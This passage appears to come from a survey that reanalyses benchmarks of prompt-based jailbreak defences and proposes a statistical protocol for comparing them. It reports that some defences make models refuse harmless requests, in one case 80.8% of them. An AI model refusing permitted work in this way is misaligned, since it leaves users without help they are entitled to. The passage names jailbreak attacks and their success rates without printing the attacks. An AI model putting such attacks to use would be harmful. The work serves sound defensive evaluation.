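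The idea came from studying the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Paragraphs questioning whether a request was safe were more common in responses that ended safely, and average entropy was lower just before these paragraphs. Kim and colleagues interpret low entropy as a sign that the model is settling on a direction, and therefore as a good time to intervene.

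They also compared the dynamic method with a reminder that always appeared in the prompt, the reasoning or the answer. The table gives their results on the same distilled model. The judges saw only final answers.

| Reminder | Safe answers, JailbreakBench | Safe requests refused, XSTest | Correct answers, maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 4.4% | 88.4% |
| In the prompt | 86.0% | 29.2% | 63.2% |
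| Always in the reasoning | 100.0% | 31.6% | 79.6% |
| Always in the answer | 99.0% | 23.6% | 74.4% |
| SafeRemind | 90.0% | 19.2% | 86.2% |

SafeRemind's safety advantage over the prompt is only four of 100 requests, which could easily be chance. Its main benefit is that it preserves more of the model's usefulness. It refused 25 fewer of the 250 safe requests than the prompt did and kept almost all of the model's maths ability, while the prompt version lost 25 points.

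The comparison probably favours placing the reminder in the reasoning, because Kim and colleagues wrote it to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning style. It begins with "Wait", which is odd at the start of a prompt, so a reminder written for the system message might do better there. Kim and colleagues did not test self-reminder, either of the prompts from Wang and colleagues, or the model with reasoning off.

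The timing of the reminder may matter less than the reminder itself. When it was inserted where entropy was above 0.5 instead of below, the safe rate was still 90.0%, and refusals of safe requests rose from 19.2% to 24.4%, a difference of 13 requests.

SafeRemind also seems to change how readily a model refuses more than how well it distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones. On XSTest, it raised refusals of unsafe requests from 33.5% to 64.5% and refusals of safe ones from 4.4% to 19.2%. Based on these rates, discrimination (d') went from 1.28 to 1.24, while the criterion (c), which is lower when a model refuses more readily, fell from 1.07 to 0.25. The refusal rates are rough because they come from a keyword list that includes "illegal" and "Hello!".

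#### An independent test

Ri and colleagues tested SafeRemind on four other reasoning models, with harder requests. The last two columns are calculated from their published rates.

| Model | ASR, before → after | Over-refusal rate, before → after | d', before → after | c, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 80.8% | 6.0% → 11.0% | 0.43 → 0.36 | 1.34 → 1.05 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 32.5% | 21.2% → 44.9% | 0.26 → 0.58 | 0.67 → −0.16 |
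| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 33.3% | 38.5% → 70.4% | 0.36 → −0.10 | 0.11 → −0.48 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 21.3% | 44.9% → 49.2% | 0.76 → 0.82 | −0.25 → −0.39 |

The criterion fell on every model, while d' rose on two and fell on two. On Qwen3-8B, SafeRemind lowered the ASR by 6.1 points, while SafePath, which puts one fixed sentence at the start of the reasoning, lowered it by 18.7. SafeRemind's more elaborate timing therefore brought no general advantage. A third method, which makes the model pause regularly to reflect on its reasoning, did not change Qwen3-8B's ASR and raised GPT-OSS's by 3.3 points.

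In the test by Ri and colleagues, SafeRemind reduced how often the reasoning switched between refusal and compliance on all four models. On Olmo, the average fell from 1.43 switches per response to 0.30. This fits poorly with Kim and colleagues' proposal that reminders work by triggering self-correction. The reminder may instead lead the model to refuse without much reconsideration, which would also explain why it affects harmless requests.

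### Other comparisons of prompts and reasoning text

Other researchers have compared text before the reasoning with text inside it, but the content usually differed too. Yang tested a safe opening for the reasoning against a safety sentence in the prompt, using AdvBench and 16 combinations of Qwen3 model and attack. The opening had a lower attack success rate in nine combinations, and the two tied at 0% in five. The sentence did better in the other two, both with AutoDAN on the smallest models. The opening includes a promise to refuse unsafe requests, which may account for some of its advantage.

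*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) uses a stronger prompt for its comparison, combining a version of self-reminder with an order to put safety above helpfulness. A method that beats Yang's short sentence might not beat this prompt. Ghosal and colleagues found that safety text in the input only marginally improved models that reason about images, while their own method of steering the early reasoning improved them greatly. That method also relies on a classifier, which gives it information that a fixed prompt doesn't have.

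The Qwen3Guard report tests a model with and without a defence in both reasoning modes, but the defence is training rather than a prompt. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B to give safe and helpful responses, using examples from both modes, then tested it on 2,000 harmful requests. The share of responses that WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, rated safe rose from 64.7% to 98.1% with reasoning off and from 59.0% to 97.4% with it on. Training therefore removed 95% of unsafe responses with reasoning off and 94% with it on. The defence was about equally effective in both modes, though this is one small model whose training covered both.

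## Benchmarks that run many defences on several model families

A benchmark that runs many defences on several models, with the same requests and judge, can show whether a defence keeps its advantage when the model or attack changes. A wording experiment on one model can't show this, but most benchmarks test each defence in only one wording.

### Equal limits for every attack

Luo and Han built one of the most carefully controlled of these benchmarks, with 19 attacks and 15 defences. Their main measure is the share of 100 JailbreakBench goals for which at least one attempt succeeds within a fixed number of queries. An attack with several variants divides its queries among them. For example, SequentialBreak, which hides the harmful request in a series of other tasks, has three templates and a limit of 36 queries, so each template gets 12 attempts per goal.

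Luo and Han follow five fairness rules and give a reason for each.

- All attackers have the same powers. Some published attacks require changing the system prompt, which users of a real service usually can't do. Here the attacker controls only the user's message and can't build on earlier replies.
- Attacks of the same type get the same number of queries, because real attackers pay for queries and risk detection. The limits run from 5 for attacks that dictate the style of the answer to 80 for attacks written by another language model.
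- Defences must preserve the quality of ordinary answers before they face any attack. Only the four best in each group go forward. Luo and Han rank the defences instead of setting a pass mark because their quality score is relative to a reference model.
- Attacks keep the same limits when they face a defence, so they stay strong and the undefended ASR remains a reliable baseline.
- The final choice of defences balances safety, answer quality and efficiency, because a real service needs all three.

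The third rule also determines which defences get an ASR. The optimised prefix from Mo and colleagues was one of six candidates that modify the input, but it did not reach the attack tests. None of the rules covers the wording of the defences.

### Small average reductions

Luo and Han tested the remaining defences on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 against five attacks that had worked well on undefended models. Four of the defences add text to the prompt: self-reminder, in-context defence, RPO and Defensive Prompt Patch (DPP), which is another optimised suffix. The single-run column, calculated from their detailed results, shows the results when each variant of an attack gets only one attempt per goal.

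| Defence | Average ASR reduction, full query limit | Average ASR reduction, single run | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reminder | 18.1% | 28.8% | −6.7% |
| In-context defence | 12.1% | 19.2% | −1.5% |
| RPO | 2.2% | 7.8% | −16.3% |
| DPP | 2.1% | 2.3% | −7.1% |

Separate guard models did much better. Screening the output with Llama Guard 3 cut the attack success rate by 67.0% and answer quality by 4.1%. The quality figures come from Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, so the table doesn't show the trade-off between safety and quality on any one model.

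The averages combine very different results for different attacks. Don't Say No (DSN), which appends optimised suffixes to the request, succeeded on 94% of goals on undefended GPT-3.5 but only 1% with the in-context defence. Across the other four attacks, that defence raised the ASR slightly on average. Without DSN, self-reminder reduced the ASR by only 6% on average. A researcher who tested one attack on one model could therefore have found the in-context defence almost perfect or useless, depending on the attack.

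#### Why the original claims were higher

Self-reminder cut ChatGPT's average ASR by 71% in the original paper. Repeated attempts explain part of the gap between that result and the smaller reductions below. Under SequentialBreak, self-reminder lowered Vicuna's single-run ASR from 51.7% to 31.3%, but with all 36 queries the ASR fell only from 100% to 96%. The average single-run reduction was still only 28.8%, so the number of attempts can't fully explain the gap.

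The choice of attacks probably matters more. Luo and Han left out prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules, because these were less effective than plain requests on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Leaving them out is sensible for a benchmark of current threats, but it excludes the attacks that self-reminder was meant to stop.

The models also differ in how much they benefit from self-reminder. Xie and colleagues' own results on Vicuna amount to a reduction of only 20%. In Luo and Han's test, the average reduction was 10% on Vicuna and 26% on GPT-3.5, so Vicuna benefited less in both studies.

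The in-context defence's results already depended on the attack in the original paper. The defence cut the ASR of transferred suffixes on Vicuna by 93%, but it cut the ASR of PAIR, which rewrites the request, by only 19%. Its strong result against DSN on GPT-3.5 agrees with the 93% figure. Luo and Han also tested a somewhat different defence, with ten refusal examples instead of the original one or two.

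#### Order and combination

Applying self-reminder first and the in-context defence second cut the average ASR by 21.9%. The reverse order cut it by 30.5% but lowered answer quality more, by 13.9% compared with 9.7%. About two thirds of the difference in ASR comes from one combination of attack and model. Under the Adaptive attack, which uses a fixed template with an optimised suffix, GPT-3.5's ASR was 78% with self-reminder first and 22% with the in-context defence first. That gap is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that putting the in-context defence first is generally better.

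Self-reminder added less when guard models were already in place. With two guards on the input and three on the output, it raised the average reduction from 95.9% to 97.4%. With only two guards on the output, it did not change the average.

Luo and Han also compared their judge's labels with their own. The judge was right about 82% of undefended responses and 90% of defended ones. These percentages fit samples of 350 and 150 responses, so the undefended sample probably includes four experiments that they picked because the automatic labels looked doubtful. The difference is therefore weak evidence that defences change the judge's errors.

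### When there is little left to prevent

Luo and Han chose Vicuna and GPT-3.5 partly because both models had high attack success rates (ASRs) without a defence, which left more room to measure improvement. In pilot runs on leading commercial models, ASRs were close to zero. Providers may also tighten their filters for accounts that repeatedly break the rules, which would change the system during the test.

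They also tested two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on 200 HarmBench goals, with reasoning off as in all their tests. They used only three combinations of defences on these models. The one that included self-reminder reduced the average ASR by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini, but it also had five guard models, so these results can't show how much the prompt contributed.

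The GPT-5.4-mini results also show how low baselines distort an average of relative reductions. Without a defence, DSN succeeded on only 4 of the 200 goals. Even if a defence stopped all four, a paired test would give a p-value of 0.125, which is weak evidence of any effect. Yet DSN has the same weight in the average as the Adaptive attack, which succeeded on 148 goals.

As a result, two very different combinations get similar scores. One, with guards on both the input and the output, let through 3 attacks out of 1,000, while the other, with guards only on the input, let through 44. Their average reductions were 92.3% and 90.4%, because one remaining DSN success counts as a reduction of only 75% for that attack.

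A high attack success rate (ASR) without a defence can also hide the defence's effect. On Vicuna and GPT-3.5, the five attacks had undefended ASRs of 91% to 100% within their query limits.

### Whether any defence is best everywhere

In *PandaGuard*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran 19 attacks and nine defences on a much larger set of 49 models, using the same 100 goals as Luo and Han. They counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave the response the maximum score of 10.

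They found no defence that was best on every measure. Some defences reduced the ASR most but lowered the quality of ordinary answers by up to 25%. SmoothLLM, which sends several altered copies of the request, used up to five times as many tokens as the undefended model. A filter that blocks unusual-looking text preserved quality but gave weaker protection. Because this conclusion is about the trade-off between safety, quality and cost, it would hold even if the same defence had the lowest ASR on every model.

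All nine defences lowered the average ASR, typically by a third to a half. Smaller open models benefited more than large commercial ones, at least partly because the commercial models had low ASRs to begin with. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were below 3% without a defence, so no defence could have lowered their ASRs by more than 3 percentage points, while DeepSeek-R1 started above 20%.

The benchmark includes reasoning models but doesn't compare the same model with reasoning on and off. Shen and colleagues found that some Qwen3 models were less safe than older Qwen2.5 models. They ran the smaller open models with default settings, which normally turn reasoning on in Qwen3, so reasoning may have contributed to the difference.

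The choice of judge matters because the judges often disagreed. Shen and colleagues compared a rule that looks for refusal phrases with three language-model judges. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.07 and 0.13. The rule gave higher attack success rates for every defence.

### Eleven defences on six open models

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested 11 defences on six small open models, including goal prioritisation, which a different team designed. They sent the models unsafe requests from XSTest without any jailbreak, and GPT-4o-mini judged the responses.

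The table gives the share of unsafe requests that each model accepted. The numbers in brackets are ranks among 12 conditions, one of which is no defence, and 1 is the safest.

| Model | No defence | Goal prioritisation | Self-reminder | In-context defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1% (8) | 7.5% (1) | 21.0% (10) | 13.0% (4) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.1% (4) | 11.5% (5) | not tested | 12.5% (7) |
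| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5% (9) | 25.6% (11) | 3.0% (3) | 6.5% (5) |
| Mistral-7B | 28.0% (10) | 10.6% (2) | 27.8% (9) | 35.0% (12) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 31.5% (11) | 7.5% (3) | 33.5% (12) | 26.0% (6) |
| Qwen2-7B | 15.0% (7) | 18.6% (11) | 18.5% (10) | 15.6% (8) |

Goal prioritisation ranks first on DeepSeek and eleventh on Llama and Qwen. Self-reminder helps on Llama but scores worse than no defence on DeepSeek, Phi and Qwen. Zhang and colleagues didn't test self-reminder on Gemma, which doesn't accept system prompts, although the original version adds text before and after the user's query and doesn't need a system prompt.

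#### Swapped request counts

The paper describes its test set as 250 unsafe and 200 safe XSTest prompts, but XSTest has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The published percentages show that only the description is wrong. A 0.5% acceptance rate on unsafe prompts is one out of 200 but would be 1.25 out of 250, and a 0.4% refusal rate on safe prompts is one out of 250 but would be 0.8 out of 200. Röttger and colleagues refer to "200 safe prompts" in one sentence, which may have caused the confusion.

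#### Which rank changes exceed noise

With 200 requests, an acceptance rate near 18% has a standard error of

√(0.18 × 0.82 / 200) ≈ 2.7 percentage points.

If two such rates are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of about 3.8 points, so a gap needs to be at least roughly 7.5 points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. The true error is probably somewhat smaller because each defence was tested on the same requests, but calculating it would require the result for each request.

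By this standard, goal prioritisation clearly helped on DeepSeek, Mistral and Phi but hurt on Llama, where acceptance rose by 18 points. On Qwen, the rise of 3.6 points could easily be chance. The conditions ranked sixth to twelfth on Qwen are within about 5 points of one another, so an eleventh place there means little. First place on DeepSeek is also uncertain, since the runner-up accepted only about two more requests.

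The evidence that self-reminder backfires is weaker than the ranks suggest. The increases on DeepSeek, Phi and Qwen are between 2.0 and 3.5 points, all within noise. On Llama, acceptance fell from 15 requests to 6, a difference of about two standard errors. The benchmark makes 65 comparisons with the undefended models, so we would expect about three differences at least this large even if no defence had any effect.

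#### Refusals of safe prompts

Zhang and colleagues also report how often each model refused XSTest's safe prompts. Their partial refusal rates don't seem to measure the same thing on every model. On harmless requests from the Open Assistant collection, one defence's full and partial refusal rates on Phi add up to 111%, so the partial rate must include full refusals. On XSTest, another defence has a full refusal rate of 80.8% and a partial rate of 0% on Mistral, so the partial rate there can't include full refusals. The table therefore uses only full refusals of safe prompts, and its values for discriminability (d') and criterion (c) are calculated from the published rates.

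| Defence and model | Unsafe accepted | Safe fully refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal prioritisation, DeepSeek | 18.1% → 7.5% | 6.8% → 20.9% | 2.40 → 2.25 | 0.29 → −0.31 |
| Goal prioritisation, Mistral | 28.0% → 10.6% | 0.4% → 6.0% | 3.23 → 2.81 | 1.03 → 0.15 |
| Goal prioritisation, Phi | 31.5% → 7.5% | 0.8% → 16.4% | 2.89 → 2.42 | 0.96 → −0.23 |
| Self-reminder, Llama | 7.5% → 3.0% | 4.8% → 11.7% | 3.10 → 3.07 | 0.11 → −0.35 |
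| Self-reminder, Qwen | 15.0% → 18.5% | 8.0% → 2.4% | 2.44 → 2.87 | 0.18 → 0.54 |

In the first four rows, the defence made the model refuse more readily without improving its ability to tell harmful prompts from safe ones. The falls in d' on Mistral and Phi are not reliable, because the undefended models fully refused only one and two safe prompts respectively. In the last row, self-reminder made Qwen refuse 14 fewer safe prompts, which is unlikely to be chance. The same text may therefore have made Llama more cautious and Qwen less so.

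Self-Defend, which checks the request for harmful intent, has the same problem in an extreme form. It had the lowest acceptance rate for unsafe requests on five of the six models. On Mistral, it accepted 1% of unsafe requests but also made the model refuse 80.8% of safe ones.

#### A ranking that depends on the requests

Paraphrasing was one of the least effective defences in this benchmark, while Shen and colleagues found it one of the strongest. A likely reason is that the requests differed. Paraphrasing can destroy the particular wording that makes a jailbreak work, but a plain harmful request doesn't depend on such wording and keeps its meaning when paraphrased. The two teams also had different models write the paraphrases, which may have contributed.

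### What one wording per defence hides

Goal prioritisation may have done poorly on Llama because of the prompt's wording rather than the idea behind it. With this defence, accuracy on school maths problems fell from 81% to 8% on Llama and from 80% to 2% on Qwen, but only from 55% to 48% on Mistral, where the defence worked well. The large losses on Llama and Qwen suggest that these models misinterpreted the prompt or answered in a format that the scoring software couldn't read. Goal prioritisation had a similar problem earlier with Llama-2, so it has a separate version for that model.

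A second benchmark supports this explanation. *SoK* (2026), a survey that includes its own tests, also ran goal prioritisation on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Unsafe accepted, Zhang and colleagues | ASR, *SoK* | Over-refusal rate, *SoK* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Goal prioritisation | 25.6% | 0.0% | 17.6% |
| Self-reminder | 3.0% | 2.0% | 22.0% |

The over-refusal rates come from XSTest's safe prompts. The ASRs are consistent with a set of 199 requests, so they probably come from XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts with one response missing. If so, a defence called goal prioritisation ranked below using no defence in one benchmark and stopped every unsafe request in the other, on what appears to be the same model and test set. The benchmarks used different judges, which might explain the 5-point gap between them without a defence but is unlikely to explain the gap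 of almost 26 points with goal prioritisation. The defence's text, its placement or the code around it probably differed between the benchmarks.

When *SoK* tested nine jailbreaks on the same model, goal prioritisation and self-reminder had almost identical average ASRs (6.2% and 6.4%). But each had an ASR at least 8 points lower than the other's on at least one attack, so a ranking based on the averages would depend on which attacks the benchmark included.

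The seven-prompt test of goal prioritisation on Vicuna-13B gives a rough idea of how much wording could affect these rankings. In that test, the ASR had a standard deviation of 5.8 points across wordings. If each defence's acceptance rate varies as much here, the standard error of the difference between two defences with rates near 18% rises from 3.8 points, from sampling error alone, to about 9. A gap would then need to be about 18 points to show that one design is generally better than the other, and most gaps between neighbouring ranks are far smaller. The variation could be quite different here, because the earlier test measured jailbreaks on an older model.

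Copying the published text, as Luo and Han did for self-reminder, makes a test easier to repeat, but neither that nor adding more models or attacks reveals this uncertainty. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which introduces another defence, goes a little further by testing self-reminder as two separate baselines, the original text and an optimised version from the designers' software. Two versions are too few to estimate a spread, but a large gap between them would show that a single score for "self-reminder" is unreliable.

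## A protocol for a valid comparison

A fair comparison of prompt-based defences tests several wordings of each defence on more than one model, with reasoning on and off, using both harmful and harmless requests. Testers have to make most of the decisions before the first run, because later analysis can't make up for using only one wording per defence or leaving out harmless requests.

### Stating the claim

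Suppose five wordings of defence A have attack success rates (ASRs) of 8%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 12%, and five wordings of defence B have ASRs of 2%, 6%, 12%, 18% and 22%. A is better on average (10% against 12%) and in the worst case (12% against 22%), but B has the best single wording (2% against 8%). Each comparison is reasonable, so the tester should choose one before seeing the results.

The average across wordings suits a claim about a kind of defence, because it estimates how well a developer's own version will work. The worst case suits a developer who can't test their version and wants to know how badly it could turn out. The best wording suits a developer who will tune the prompt before release. *State of What Art?* (2024), which argues against testing models with a single prompt, recommends using the average over a large collection of prompts to measure robustness, and each model's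 best prompt to choose a model to build on.

The highest ASR among ten wordings is an awkward target, because testing an eleventh can raise it but never lower it. A quantile, such as the ASR that only one wording in ten exceeds, doesn't have this problem. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) cites an efficient method for estimating such quantiles across prompt templates.

The claim must also specify which requests it covers. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second, which has wider confidence intervals. Claims about defences nearly always concern the wider population.

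NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the group formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, recommends preregistration, or settling the research approach and objectives before collecting data. The guidance is mainly for capability tests and excludes safeguard testing, but preregistration applies just as well to defences. A tester should record the main comparison and the smallest difference that would matter in practice. To show that two defences are equally good, the tester also needs to set an equivalence margin in advance, because failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that there is none.

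### Choosing the baselines and wordings

The comparison needs two baselines, one with no added text and one with a neutral text of the same length and in the same position as the defence. The neutral text should not mention safety, refusal or helpfulness. It could describe how to format dates and headings, for example.

The neutral text matters because any added text lengthens the input and may replace a default system message. Suppose the ASR is 30% with no added text, 26% with the neutral text and 12% with the defence. The defence lowers the ASR by 18 percentage points in total, but only 14 of those are due to its content. Gupta and Tanwisuth had a baseline without a prompt for only some of their models and left it out of their main tests, so those tests compare safety prompts with one another and don't show how much difference having one makes.

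To produce the wordings, the tester can first write a specification that lists the defence's instructions and any exceptions or examples. Several people or language models then each write a version from the specification, and someone else checks that every version gives the same instructions. If the defence has a published text, that text should be one of the versions so that readers can compare the results with earlier ones.

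Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires prompt variants to share the same task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. One of his tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, shows why. Four prompt variants gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompt wording explained 2.7% of the variance in the average score. A fifth variant left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the output limit cut off many responses. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance to 70%.

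*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that wording always matters much. It tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and traced much of the apparent sensitivity to rigid scoring, such as rejecting a correct answer because it used a synonym. When a language model judged the answers, scores varied far less between prompts. But these templates only presented a task, whereas the wording of a defence is the treatment being tested. Its effect could be larger or smaller than that of the templates, so the tester has to measure it.

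### Tuning every defence equally

Developers usually put more work into their own defence than into its rivals. To keep this from deciding the result, each defence should get the same number of candidate wordings, the same instructions for improving those wordings and the same number of test calls. If the tester tunes one defence separately for each model, they should do the same for the others. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found that the best template for one model was also the best for another on only about 30% of datasets, so tuning all the defences on a single model could favour whichever suits that model. Those datasets were for classification tasks, and the figure may differ for refusals.

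Tuning must use different requests from the final test. Suppose ten wordings have the same true ASR, and each measured rate has an independent error of 3 points. The lowest of the ten will on average be about 4.6 points below the true rate, purely by chance. If the tester picks that wording and reports the same score, the defence looks better than it is. Messing gives the general formula for this inflation,

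E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] · σ,

where K is the number of variants tried, the Zs are draws from a standard normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the measurement error. For K = 10, the first factor is 1.54.

NAAIMES suggests setting aside two to five items for exploration, then using 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With 300 requests in the final test, the tuning set would contain 700 to 1,200. The guidance describes these percentages as a rule of thumb, and a much smaller tuning set may be enough for choosing among ten short texts.

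To support a claim about the average wording, the tester should tune only the specification and then write ten new wordings for the test. Keeping the ten best of 100 candidates would instead estimate the performance of tuned wordings.

### Choosing requests and settings

Each harmful request should have a harmless partner on the same topic, so that the tester can calculate discriminability (d') and the criterion (c) as well as the ASR.

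Matched harmless requests are deliberately difficult, so the over-refusal rate on them is a poor estimate of the rate for ordinary users. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared the text of AdvBench and HarmBench requests with 9,089 real user queries. The average similarity was about 0.18 within the benchmarks but 0.06 between the benchmarks and the real queries. A separate sample of everyday requests would show how often a defence refuses harmless requests in normal use.

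Attackers must be able to adapt their attacks to the defence, because a score on unadapted attacks shows only how well the defence works against attackers who don't know about it. The comparison should use the same number of attempts per goal for every defence, and the same rule for combining the results.

The chat template, default system text and token limit should also stay the same across defences. The token limit must be high enough for the model to finish with reasoning on, and the tester should count responses that never reach an answer. NAAIMES also recommends recording the provider, because companies that host the same model may run it with different context lengths or numerical precision. Comparing results from a short run with published scores before the main test can reveal a faulty template or a degraded copy of the model.

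*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove randomness, unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. A model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time at normal temperature may answer it correctly every time at zero. In one of Miller's examples, rounding the chances to 0% or 100% in this way triples the smallest variance that repeated sampling can achieve. Similarly, a request that gets past a defence 40% of the time at normal temperature could fail every time at zero.

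### Checking the judge in every condition

The choice of judge can matter more than anything else in the test. Messing had three language models judge 141 responses from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Differences between the judges' average ratings accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Using three judges with three prompts each was projected to cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The prompts in this test were the judges' instructions, so the results don't show how much a defence's wording matters.

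Averaging several judges' scores doesn't help if the judges all make the same mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues cite HarmBench's finding that the measured ASR falls as the target model's outputs get longer, and suggest that the judge's errors may change with length. A defence's wording and the reasoning mode can both change output length. People therefore need to label responses from every combination of defence, mode and model, without knowing which combination each response came from.

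A random sample of responses is inefficient when attacks rarely succeed, because it contains few harmful ones. The tester can instead label some responses that the judge flagged as harmful and some that it didn't. If q is the share flagged, a the share of flagged responses that people confirm as harmful and b the share of unflagged ones that people find harmful, the corrected ASR is

q·a + (1 − q)·b.

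Suppose the judge flags 12% of responses. People label 50 flagged responses and confirm 40 as harmful, then label 50 unflagged ones and find one harmful. The corrected ASR is 0.12 × 0.80 + 0.88 × 0.02, or 11.4%. That one missed response adds 1.8 points, so supporting a claim of a very low ASR requires labelling many more unflagged responses.

### A worked design

An example test covers four defences with ten wordings each, on three models in both reasoning modes. It uses 150 harmful and 150 harmless requests, so each wording requires 3 × 2 × 300 = 1,800 responses.

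| Condition | Number of texts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Four defences, ten wordings each | 40 | 72,000 |
| Neutral texts, one matched to each defence | 4 | 7,200 |
| No added text | – | 1,800 |
| Total | | 81,000 |

The 72,000 responses cover one attempt per request. Testing a claim about ten attempts at each harmful goal would require 396,000 responses, since only the harmful half needs repeating.

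The tester runs all ten wordings of a defence on every model, with reasoning on and off. If a wording is unusually strong in both modes, its extra strength cancels out when the tester compares them. If the tester used different wordings in each mode, a chance difference between the wordings could look like an effect of reasoning.

#### Why more requests can't replace more wordings

Suppose the true ASRs of different wordings of one defence have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. This is an assumption, close to the 5.8 points for goal prioritisation on Vicuna-13B and well above the 1.8 on ChatGPT. If σ is this standard deviation and V is the number of wordings per defence, wording alone gives the gap between two defences a standard error of

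√(σ²/V + σ²/V) = σ · √(2/V).

With one wording each, that is 5 × √2, or 7.1 points. With ten each, it is 2.2 points. The number of requests doesn't appear in the formula. Running one wording of each defence on a million requests wouldn't show which defence is better, just as measuring one Dutch person and one Italian very precisely wouldn't show which country has taller people.

A larger test can be more misleading, because its confidence interval shrinks around the result for one setup. Messing showed this with judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two model answers is better. With one judge, one prompt and 2,000 comparisons, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 78% of the time.

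The full calculation adds the error from requests. For N harmful requests on one model in one mode, the variance of the gap is approximately

2σ²/V + ω²/N + 2τ²/(N·V).

Here ω is the standard deviation, across requests, of the true difference between the two defences. The last term covers variation specific to a single response, including sampling randomness and the interaction between wording and request, and τ is its standard deviation. The table assumes that σ is 5 points, ω is 24 and τ is 32, which is consistent with an average ASR of about 20%. Every row uses 1,500 harmful responses per defence.

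| Wordings | Harmful requests | Standard error of the gap | Gap detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 7.2 points | 20 points |
| 5 | 300 | 3.6 points | 10 points |
| 10 | 150 | 3.2 points | 9 points |
| 30 | 50 | 3.8 points | 11 points |

The last column is 2.8 times the standard error, the usual multiple for detecting a real difference 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. Ten wordings and 150 requests is close to the best split under these assumptions, but it can't reliably detect a gap of 3 points on a single model. That would take at least 44 wordings of each defence, however many requests the tester used.

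### Analysing the results

Since all the defences face the same requests, the tester should analyse differences request by request. Suppose a model answers each of 150 harmful requests once with defence text A and once with text B. Attacks succeed on 36 requests with A and on 24 with B. Of the requests where at least one attack succeeds, 20 succeed with both texts, 16 only with A and four only with B.

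Treating the two sets as independent gives a gap of 8 points with a standard error of 4.6, which isn't significant. The paired calculation uses the 150 individual differences and gives a standard error of 2.9, which makes the same gap significant. An exact test on the 20 requests where the outcomes differed gives a p-value of 0.012. Pairing helps because it removes the variation that comes from some requests being harder than others for any attack. The result still applies only to these two texts.

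Ten responses to one request aren't ten independent observations either. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. A comparison of defences should likewise resample each harmful request together with its harmless partner. This covers only the uncertainty from requests, so the tester also has to resample wordings or include them in a statistical model.

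Confusion about the unit of analysis also occurs in developers' reports. Kaur describes an evaluation of Claude 2 in which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported problems on four prompts. That is 1.2% of prompts, but readers can't work out the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

#### A model with requests and wordings

A mixed-effects logistic model can handle all of this at once. Let Y be 1 if an attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. For request i, defence d, wording v, mode m and language model l,

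log[Pr(Y = 1) / Pr(Y = 0)] = μ + D_d + M_m + L_l + (DM)_dm + (DL)_dl + (ML)_ml + u_i + u_id + w_v(d) + w_v(d)m.

The terms in capitals are fixed effects, estimated separately for each defence, mode and language model. The terms u and w are random effects, treated as draws from a wider population of requests and wordings.

- D_d is the average effect of a defence, and (DM)_dm is the extra effect of that defence in a given reasoning mode. The second is the defence-by-mode term.
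- (DL)_dl and (ML)_ml allow the effects of the defence and the mode to differ between language models.
- u_i makes some requests easier to exploit than others, and u_id lets a defence work better on some requests than on others.
- w_v(d) is the effect of a particular wording. The notation v(d) means that wordings are nested within defences, because the third wording of a role-oriented prompt has nothing in common with the third wording of a task-oriented one.
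- w_v(d)m lets the effect of a wording change with the mode.

If each defence has only one wording, no software can separate the wording effect w_v(d) from the defence effect D_d. Messing also treats language models as fixed because researchers usually choose them deliberately, and three models would be too few to estimate how much models vary in general. He recommends making reasoning mode a separate factor, since turning reasoning on can change more than rewording a prompt does.

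The defence-by-mode term is on the log-odds scale. For the role prompt on Qwen3-8B, the odds ratios were 26.6 with reasoning off and 9.1 with it on, which would give an interaction of ln(26.6/9.1), or about 1.07. In percentage points, however, the same data showed a larger effect with reasoning on, so the tester should also report the four underlying rates. The tester can use the same kind of model for harmless requests, with refusal as the outcome.

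NIST found that such models can give narrower confidence intervals than simple averages, but they require more assumptions. If a defence stops every attack, an ordinary logistic model can't produce a finite estimate of its effect. A Bayesian version with mild prior assumptions can, but an exact upper bound on the ASR is easier to interpret.

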